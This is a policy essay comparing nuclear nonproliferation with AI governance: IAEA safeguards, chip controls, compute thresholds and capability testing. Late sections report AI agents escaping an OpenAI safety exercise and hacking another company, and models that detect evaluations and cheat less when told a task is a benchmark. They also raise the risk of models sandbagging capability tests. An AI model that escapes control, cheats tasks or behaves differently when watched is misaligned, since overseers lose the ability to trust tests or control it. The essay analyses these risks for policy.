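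Denaturing uranium means diluting uranium-235 with the much more common uranium-238, and only an enrichment plant can undo the dilution. Denaturing plutonium relies on plutonium-240, which builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. Plutonium-240 gives off stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early, so the bomb blows itself apart before most of the plutonium has reacted. Chemical processing cannot separate either isotope from the useful one, because isotopes of an element behave almost identically in chemical reactions.

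Within weeks the government had to correct the public's impression. In April the State Department (1946) released a statement by scientists that blamed the misunderstanding on secrecy about the technical facts. The scientists explained that a bomb made from denatured material might in some cases still work, though less powerfully, and that denaturing alone could not remove the danger. Their caution was justified. In 1962 the United States exploded a device containing what it later described as reactor-grade plutonium, and the IAEA now treats almost all plutonium as usable in weapons. Diluting uranium has proved a much better protection. Like the scientists in 1946, developers who try to remove dangerous abilities from a model have to consider how hard it would be for someone to undo the change.

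### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. His version would have prevented countries from using their Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union instead proposed that countries first ban and destroy all nuclear weapons, then negotiate controls.

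Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its programme while the Americans still had the bomb. Under the Soviet timetable, the Americans would have given up the bomb before anyone could check that the Soviet Union wasn't building one. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Stalin was probably unwilling to give up the Soviet programme on any terms, so a better timetable might not have saved the plan.

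An agreement between the United States and China to limit frontier AI would raise the same timing problem. The country that was ahead would want inspections in place before it slowed down, and the other would be reluctant to admit inspectors while its rival was still ahead.

### Peaceful use in return for inspection

Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021) traces a sequence from the Baruch Plan through Atoms for Peace and the IAEA to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The later steps reversed the decision of 1946. Countries may now run their own reactors, and even enrichment plants, if they accept inspection, an arrangement the consultants had thought hopeless.

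Under the treaty's bargain, countries without the bomb accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in return for the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Exporters may send them nuclear material and specialised equipment only under safeguards. The system grew slowly. Haydn Belfield notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the earliest IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The standard agreement for inspections came in the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency's founding.

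Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, call the agency's safeguards extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but only nine have them today. Safeguards are only part of the reason, because many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead. Still, the consultants were too pessimistic about inspection.

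Countries can also accept a stricter version of the bargain. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. By their account, the partners receive reactor fuel from abroad and agree not to enrich uranium themselves, so they get electricity without running enrichment plants, the most dangerous facilities in the system. The nearest equivalent in AI is selling access to a model over an API while the developer keeps the weights.

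### What the inspectors count

Safeguards depend on agreement about how much material matters. The IAEA calls this a significant quantity, the approximate amount that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235). For low-enriched uranium it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because turning that into a bomb takes more work. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These deadlines roughly follow how long a country would need to turn each material into a weapon.

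To find out whether anything is missing, a plant balances its books:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Inspectors can count and seal the fuel assemblies in a power reactor. A plant that dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium holds its material as liquid and powder, and every measurement has an error. If such a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's plant at Rokkasho, a 1 percent error in the annual balance is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of noticing a loss, while raising false alarms in 5 percent of years with no loss, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the error. They therefore could not reliably detect a theft of less than about 260 kilograms from the annual balance alone, so the IAEA adds cameras, seals, frequent checks and its own samples.

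An AI inspectorate could easily count chips, which are separate objects like fuel assemblies. Checking what the chips have computed would be harder, because computation leaves no material to weigh afterwards.

### How close reactor fuel is to a bomb

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, while weapons designers prefer around 90. Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent is already done by the time it can be used as reactor fuel. Of every 140 atoms in natural uranium, about one is uranium-235. A plant must remove about 118 of the other atoms to reach 4.5 percent, and only about 21 more to reach 90 percent.

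Engineers measure the effort in separative work. They give each concentration *x* a value

V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*))

The work is then the mass of the product times its value, plus the mass of the waste times its value, minus the mass of the feed times its value. The table applies the formula to one significant quantity, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. It assumes the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235 and the later stages return their leftovers at the natural concentration.

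| Uranium-235 content | Uranium needed | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent (natural) | 6,060 kg | None |
| 4.5 percent (reactor fuel) | 655 kg | 76 percent |
| 20 percent (lower limit of highly enriched) | 129 kg | 92 percent |
| 90 percent (weapons) | 28 kg | All |

A large power reactor uses roughly 25 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, so 655 kilograms is less than 3 percent of one year's supply. A plant big enough to supply that reactor could in theory enrich the 655 kilograms to weapons grade in about three days. Rearranging the machines and starting them up would take longer, but the plant would not need much new equipment.

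Little additional work therefore separates reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium, so inspectors rely on other features of enrichment for warning. They can measure the concentration of uranium-235 as a single number. Reactor operators do not need to exceed 5 percent, so enriching beyond that calls for an explanation. Enrichment plants also leave traces, and Afina and Lewis note that routine inspections can detect tiny amounts of nuclear material.

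### Are civil and dangerous AI abilities as close?

Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has sharp lines between peaceful and military use, whereas no narrow capability or "mode" separates a harmless AI system from a harmful one. A model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They are right about AI, but they exaggerate how sharp the nuclear line is. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material, though inspectors can tell which by testing what the plant produces. With a general-purpose model, the same product can serve both harmless and harmful purposes.

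The distance between permitted and forbidden AI also depends on how it is measured. Measured by computation, the two can be further apart than reactor fuel and bomb material. If the law drew its line at 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer with a lawful 10²⁵ FLOP model would have done a tenth of the computation needed for a model at the line, compared with three quarters of the work in the uranium example. But a developer can sometimes add a dangerous ability without training a new model from scratch. Klyman and Piliero say that removing a model's protections by fine-tuning (a little further training) is easy and cheap. A wrapper of the kind Aguirre mentions can turn a passive model into an agent with no further training.

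Some dangerous abilities are almost identical to civil ones. A model that finds flaws in software so that a company can repair them has also done most of an attacker's work, and no company buying the service would accept a version that was bad at finding flaws. Knowledge of how to grow and spread a particular pathogen is different, since most customers never need it. A regulator could forbid it without making the product much less useful, just as a 5 percent enrichment limit does not hinder most reactor operators. The nuclear precedent supports limits on knowledge of this kind more than limits on general skills such as programming or planning.

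### Chips and uranium compared

Many proposals treat advanced AI chips as the counterpart of uranium. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, gives several reasons for building verification around computing power. For example, large data centres are detectable, chips are physical objects that governments can withhold, and a site's computing capacity is measurable. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy.

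Belfield adds that the chip industry is more concentrated than the nuclear one. The rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, cover goods that each have 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three. He and his co-authors estimate that these chips are less than 1 percent of all high-end chips, so a rule about them would not affect most of the electronics industry.

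| Property | Uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | None for a country starting from scratch | Older chips and better algorithms can replace some of them |
| Suppliers | Several for each controlled good | One to three at many steps |
| Detection | Tiny traces can reveal secret work | Big sites draw a lot of power, but a finished model carries no trace an inspector can swab for |
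| Counting | Bulk material has measurement error | Chips are separate objects and can have serial numbers |
| Stockpiling | Keeps almost indefinitely | Newer chips overtake old ones within a few years |
| Reuse | A bomb uses up its material | One chip can help train many models |
| Copying the product | Each bomb needs more material | A copy of a model costs almost nothing |

Chips compare well on suppliers, counting and stockpiling. Belfield stresses stockpiling, because a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying chips, and suppliers can stop selling if a country breaks the rules. The last two rows show a serious problem for anyone who wants to limit sales or use. Nuclear inspectors can follow uranium from the mine to the reactor and into storage as spent fuel, but a company can move a model out of the data centre without moving any chips, and customers can run it on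 other hardware. Chip controls therefore work much better for rules about which models a company may train than for rules about what a customer may do with a permitted model.

### Which IAEA tools would transfer

An overall resemblance between AI and nuclear technology matters less if the aim is only to borrow an inspection method. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) takes no position on an "IAEA for AI". She looks for equivalents, in AI development and computing hardware, of 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programmes. She judges them by technical difficulty, whether they need cooperation between countries, who would want to adopt them, and how soon they could start.

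The agency sorts its evidence into what countries declare, what its inspectors collect, and everything else, such as news reports. Analysts compare the three, so to go undetected, a false declaration has to match evidence that the country doesn't control. Krawec discusses one tool at each level of feasibility.

She rates a public database highest. An IAEA system automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear work, and labels them by country and facility. It updates twice a day, and each analyst spends between five minutes and an hour a day correcting entries. Researchers could build a similar database for AI, covering model releases, patents and chip shipments, without permission from any government or company.

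Countries can also voluntarily tell the IAEA more than the law requires, for example about small uranium shipments. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. They could also publish records of misuse, detailed results of attack tests and summaries of the computation they used. Krawec expects some developers to cooperate in the hope of avoiding stricter laws.

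She rates the physical inventory lowest. Nuclear plants must list all their material by type, amount, form and location, and inspectors check the list. An AI company would list the chips, servers, memory, network equipment and cooling systems in each data centre, and submit the list confidentially. Counting the equipment would be fairly simple, but no international body has the authority to demand the list.

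Her ratings measure how easily each tool could start, and the easiest, a database of public information, contributes least to verification by itself. It can show that a company's statements conflict, but a company will not publish what it wants to hide. The chip inventory is closest to the core of nuclear safeguards, but it needs a treaty first. Inspectors would also want to know how the chips are used, and even an accurate list of 100,000 chips does not show whether they ran a chemistry tutor or trained a forbidden model.

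Others are more hopeful about verification. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics, but still concludes that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would install special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on nuclear arms control to argue for starting the technical work even when an agreement looks unlikely, and for defining terms carefully. For instance, negotiators would have to settle what counts as one training run, or a company could split a forbidden run into two permitted ones.

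### A bargain for chips

Countries need a reason to join an inspection system, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave them one by offering peaceful nuclear technology. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), whose title recalls Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposes a similar bargain. Member countries would promise to regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and use measures such as controls on chip exports and cloud computing access to stop outsiders from undercutting the first two promises. The shared benefits would give countries that would otherwise gain little from AI a reason to join.

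Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement sets out the export part in more detail. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country whose AI rules an international agency had not certified. A country that failed could be certified later and start buying again. He concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and ways to train models with less computation. It would also divide the world into countries that may have a powerful technology and those that may not, a lasting complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China might see it as another hostile act, although Belfield points out that, unlike plain export controls, it would offer a way back to normal trade.

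Neither bargain explains why the two leading AI powers would limit themselves. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each of them. In a simple example, this depends on how much a country gains by racing alone and how likely the other is to hold back. Suppose each country scores 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If a country that races alone scores 4, each does better by racing whatever the other does. But suppose racing alone scores only 2, because the winner may lose control of its own system. If the other side holds back with probability *p*, restraint scores 3*p* on average and racing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half.

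Under the second set of scores, evidence that the other side is complying can decide whether a government holds back. Martin and Kelly discuss that evidence in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), published in Just Security the next day. They propose constraints on both the development and the deployment of frontier AI that others can verify, companies can report and independent auditors can examine. Their model is broader than a chip agreement because it also applies after an AI system has been trained. But reports and audits alone cannot make restraint rational for a government that believes in the first set of scores and expects to win the race. That government would also need to fear the penalty for cheating. Researchers from the United States and China have begun to work on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues,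 2026) uses past cooperation to explore what the two governments could realistically check.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The strong precedent is for non-proliferation combined with norms about use, in which the leading powers keep the technology and stop others from getting it. Proposals such as Aguirre's depend on the leaders giving something up themselves, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is poor evidence that they would. Emery-Xu and colleagues think an international monopoly, as in the 1946 plan, is worth reconsidering, partly because it would need less intrusive monitoring. They conclude that it is too early to tell which option is most feasible.

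### The case against the comparison

In AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn argue that the nuclear weapons framework doesn't fit AI, for three reasons. The first is that AI has more general uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI has uses in almost every industry, and most of its military uses are not weapons. Controls designed to keep a technology scarce would therefore sacrifice much more in AI than they did in nuclear energy. Supporters of restrictions can answer that no serious proposal restricts AI in general. The consultants of 1946 also left radioactive tracers and small reactors to anyone with a licence, and Belfield's rules would reach perhaps five to ten large companies. But the most general models are also the most valuable, so narrower restrictions would reduce the loss but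 not eliminate it.

Their second reason is that AI has no excludable input, meaning one that suppliers can reliably withhold. They describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel", which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of Nvidia's advanced chips to China, Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Belfield answers that the supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and that most assessments in 2024 found the smuggling relatively small. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can delay a country's competitors. The two sides therefore disagree less about chips than about how long a control has to last. A few years may be enough if the goal is to gain time to develop safety methods, but not if it is to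 keep superintelligence from ever being built.

The third reason is that even one old, crude nuclear bomb changes a country's position in the world, while AI becomes more useful by degrees, so there is no obvious point at which to stop its spread. This contrast holds for bombs but not for the uranium that inspectors monitor. Enrichment is continuous, and people chose the 20 percent line. At 20 percent, 92 percent of the work of reaching weapons grade is already done, and nothing sudden happens between 19 and 21 percent. Governments can enforce an arbitrary line if everyone accepts it and they can measure which side a country is on. They could probably set such a line for the computation used in AI, but much less easily for AI's abilities.

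Afina and Lewis, writing for the British institute Chatham House in 2023, objected that governments built the nuclear regime after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons did, whereas there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk. They thought fear of such a risk was drawing attention from harms already affecting minorities and poorer countries. They also argued that software is difficult or impossible to contain because it is intangible, especially when developers publish it openly.

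Belfield replies that a finished model may be intangible, but training it takes expensive machines and a great deal of electricity. He also thinks tests of each new model can supply the missing evidence. Events since 2023 have weakened the objection. The agents that escaped an OpenAI exercise and hacked another company are far from an existential threat, but they are evidence of a loss of control that was hypothetical in 2023. The point about open software still applies once someone has published a model's weights. Afina and Lewis suggest the US Food and Drug Administration as a better example, with staged launches, audits and risk assessments. This approach is close to a licence for a defined use.

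Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, is more concerned with how the comparison affects policy. She finds it helpful in one respect. Just as an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval, the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a missile does its damage directly, within about half an hour, while a released model does harm later, when many people misuse it. No nuclear decision resembles giving the public a powerful, adaptable capability. Her argument leads towards outside control over releases, which inspectors looking for diverted material would not provide.

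Gibbons also warns against treating AI as a new Manhattan Project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and in 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons wants the government to have room and time to deal with the dangers, and a race leaves little of either. Supporters of the nuclear comparison can reply that it also includes what came after the Manhattan Project. Less than a year after the project succeeded, Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants wrote that the hazards of atomic war would be "very great indeed" as long as nations competed in the field.

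## Should the legal line follow computing power, tested capability or declared use?

The 20 percent line in uranium enrichment works because inspectors can measure which side of it a sample falls on. A law that limits AI sales also needs a measurable criterion. The proposed criteria are the computing power used to develop a model, what the model can do in tests, and what the seller says a product is for. They differ in how early a regulator can apply them and in the kinds of errors they lead to.

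| Test | Earliest point of use | What it lets through by mistake | What it stops by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Before training | Small models with a dangerous speciality, or models that learned from a larger one | Large models that are harmless |
| Tested capability | During training, on a half-finished model | Models whose abilities the testers failed to bring out | Models that do well on the test but badly at the real task |
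| Declared use | When a company applies to sell a product | Products that customers turn to other purposes | Valuable uses that nobody thought to declare |

### Counting computation

A developer can work out the computation for a training run before starting it. For the usual kind of language model, training takes about six FLOP for each parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) and each token (a word or part of a word in the training text). A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

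6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The thresholds in law and in the proposals are powers of ten, so raising the exponent by one means ten times as much computation. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It would pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in three days. It would take a month to pass 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order that has since been rescinded, and more than nine months to reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷.

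In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) support thresholds of this kind as a first step, because they affect only the few companies that can pay for such runs. But the paper calls computing power "just a proxy" for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. Either proxy can be wrong, since a very large model that generates video may be no use to a terrorist, while a small model trained on viral genomes might be. The 2023 order allowed for this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

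### What counts towards the total

Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a large model and 3 × 10²⁵ on a small one that learns from it. The usual count includes only the small model's own run, which is well below 10²⁶. Aguirre would count both runs, for a total of 8.3 × 10²⁶. He includes every computation that could have changed the model's output, and stops only where a person has significantly changed the input. His count for a fine-tuned model likewise includes the computation spent on the model it started from.

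This closes an obvious loophole, but the totals could grow in ways that are hard to audit. A company that distils a rival's model through an API may not know how much computation the rival used. Laboratories also use AI to write their training programs, and on a literal reading the computation behind that AI counts too. If a laboratory's models each needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of new computation and each helped to build the next, the fourth model's total would be 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would break the cap, although no single run came near it. The laboratory could reply that its engineers had significantly changed the AI's code, and the regulator would have to judge whether that was true.

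Aguirre also leaves out trial models that people examine and discard. That keeps the accounts manageable, but what the engineers learned from the trials still goes into the final model.

He would make the owners of AI hardware report the computation it performs. Any linked cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, roughly a thousand H100s, would also need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. At full speed, such a cluster needs about four months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and 32 years to reach 10²⁷, so the rule would catch a forbidden run long before it finished.

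### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the gain from better techniques and data at about threefold a year. At that rate, work that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today will take 10²⁷ ÷ 3ᵗ after *t* years. It reaches 10²⁶ when 3ᵗ equals 10:

*t* = ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years, or about 25 months.

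Laws can take about three years to pass, as the EU's AI Act did. Over that time a threefold yearly gain multiplies to 27-fold, so a threshold in the first draft of a law could be badly out of date when the law takes effect.

Training efficiency does not improve at the same rate for every model. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A high compute threshold may therefore become outdated sooner than a low one.

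The threefold rate also comes from before 2026, and there are signs that progress has sped up since. The best public evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives this loss for the company's models since GPT-3.5. The evaluation group METR analysed the data for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability that OpenAI's best model gave to the correct next token used to rise by 2 percent a year and now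 rises by 17 percent.

These numbers can't be converted directly into a rate of ageing, because loss falls with more computation as well as with better methods. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), also gives a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. If that is right, the curve should flatten again.

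Evidence from another company is harder to explain as catching up. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has made progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks a METR investigation shows that the company has already crossed it. Anthropic has said only that it may do so imminently. If training efficiency is also improving twice as fast, a threefold gain a year becomes ninefold, and the 25 months would shrink to about 13. Legislators should probably treat 25 months as the optimistic figure.

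Aguirre expects the cap on computing power to become outdated and would let an international agency lower it as algorithms improve. That works only if the agency can act within months and companies accept that a model they are already planning may become illegal.

### Computation at the time of use

A training threshold also takes no account of what customers spend on running a model. Suppose a model finds a working attack on some piece of software once in every thousand attempts, and the attacker can check each attempt automatically. A single attempt will almost certainly fail. The chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is

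1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 percent.

The attacker has bought a reliable ability with computing time, and the model's training total has not changed.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, make the same trade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time these models appeared. Developers were then making models think for longer and using more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Epoch does not claim to separate the two effects. One of its four measures, a test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

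*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) observes that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks has been possible only with models that cost more to run. That cost restrains misuse somewhat, though it will deter a casual criminal more than a government. Aguirre's second cap, of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, would limit how fast a system can compute but not how long it can run, so a system running just below the cap for a month would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

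### Using prediction as the measure

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures because he wants developers to compare their models by pretraining loss and base shared safety standards on that measure. As described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), laboratories would adopt common limits, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

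A limit based on pretraining loss would stay useful for longer than one based on FLOP, because loss measures what pretraining achieved. A developer that finds a more efficient algorithm gets a lower loss from the same compute and reaches the limit sooner. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would also encourage laboratories to get more capability from reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

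Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies divide text into tokens differently and use different data, so a regulator could not easily compare their scores. He still thinks the measure is useful, and it seems to be for following one company's models over time. As a legal limit, it has much the same weakness as a training threshold, because a model can become far more capable after it is measured.

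### What a failed test means

A capability test more directly addresses the legal question of whether a model can do something dangerous. If a model breaks into a practice network, it can break into networks of that kind. A failed test is less conclusive, because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way, withheld a useful tool or stopped too soon. Given 300 attempts, the model in the earlier example would have a 74 percent chance of never succeeding.

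Researchers have missed AI models' abilities for long periods. According to Anderljung and Korinek, researchers had wide access to GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered that it reasoned much better when told to "think step by step". A regulator who tested it in good faith at release would have underestimated its ability to reason.

A more recent case is the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In July, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, did so badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to the official harness, the program that connects a model to the games,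 which did not keep the model's reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI changed that and let the model condense its earlier work when it ran out of room. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

By September, scores differed enough between harnesses to decide which side of a legal line a model fell on. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness, in a run that cost 26,000 dollars, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It scored 99.9 percent on OpenAI's harness, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one.

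If a law passed in March 2026 had banned the sale of any model scoring above 80 percent, the limit would have seemed remote, but a model would have reached it within six months. Astra's legality would then have depended on which of the two harnesses was used to test it. The law could count the best score that anyone can obtain, since a criminal would also use the best harness available. But a product's legal status could then change months after its release because someone else had published a better harness.

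Compute thresholds might have missed part of this progress. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a team called Tufa Labs won the year's open competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56 percent, using a system that anyone can download and run offline. Small teams also did well on the previous version of the test, where the winning score rose from 24 percent to 91 percent in a year.

A high score on puzzle games is only indirect evidence that a model is dangerous. The same is true of many tests on more alarming subjects. A model that answers written questions about virology as well as an expert may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory, so a ban based on the written test could block a good teaching tool without making anyone safer.

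Better tests would reduce both kinds of error, but they are getting harder to write. METR's latest survey, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger one. Testers then need longer tasks and skilled people to attempt them for comparison.

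### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

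A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, and it may behave no differently. But there is some evidence that awareness of being tested affects what models do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a writer who goes by peralice gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57 percent to 53. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but a regulator who saw only the 7 percent figure would have underestimated the problem almost fivefold.

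Anthropic looks for this effect by examining a model's internal activity. Its reviewers found that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company says little about how far the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, outsiders cannot correct the test results for the effect.

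These findings mostly concern good behaviour, whereas the concern for a capability limit is a model that fails tests on purpose. None of the findings shows a model doing that. To behave well in alignment tests and perform badly in capability tests, a model would need to tell the two apart. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models are increasingly able to do so. The models often notice that the surroundings look fake or that a temptation is a trap.

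Testers can make it harder for a model to hide a dangerous ability by fine-tuning it on the dangerous task itself. They can also study records of ordinary use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. But a regulator should need much less evidence to restrict a model that has shown a dangerous ability than to clear one that has not.

### Are only uses harmful?

Some critics think that both computing power and capability are the wrong things to regulate. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argues that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself, because a model is a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others and does nothing until somebody connects it to a system that can act. He also argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, just as no manufacturer can make a pen that cannot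 be used for blackmail.

Howard thinks that trying to guarantee that a model can't be misused would be dangerous. Developers would have to keep the full model to themselves and offer everyone else a narrow, filtered service. If AI became very powerful, the few people with full access would have an enormous advantage, and everyone who wanted power would try to join them or steal the model. He would rather hold people liable for harmful applications and require disclosure when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He would also secure dangerous equipment directly, such as machines that can print DNA. Protecting every one of those machines would be a big job, but a much smaller one than policing the world's computers.

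One objection to regulating by declared use is that some abilities are dangerous no matter who has them or what they intend. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares a product that assesses job applicants with the general model underneath it. The product is risky because of its purpose, but the model may be risky before anyone has chosen a use for it, because a thief could take it or it could escape its developer's control. Anderljung and Korinek agree that rules on use can deal with many harms, and note that many harmful uses are already crimes. But the developer often cannot see the circumstances that make a request harmful. They would therefore let only vetted researchers use a system that could identify new pathogens, and would have software companies fix the flaws a model finds before hackers can use the model.

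Whether Howard's approach is enough depends on whether anyone can still stop the harm after the model has helped. Rules on use are much stronger against making a virus than against breaking into a hospital's computers. Making a virus takes DNA, equipment and a laboratory, which suppliers can refuse to sell, while the break-in may take only a computer.

Events have also undercut Howard's claim that development is harmless. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so during a safety exercise that involved no customer. Howard could fairly answer that running a model with access to tools is already a use, but a licence that takes effect when a company declares what it wants to sell would have come too late. His warning about concentrated power holds up better, and it applies to any rule that keeps the strongest models from the public, whether the limit is set in FLOP or test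 scores.

### Putting the tests in order

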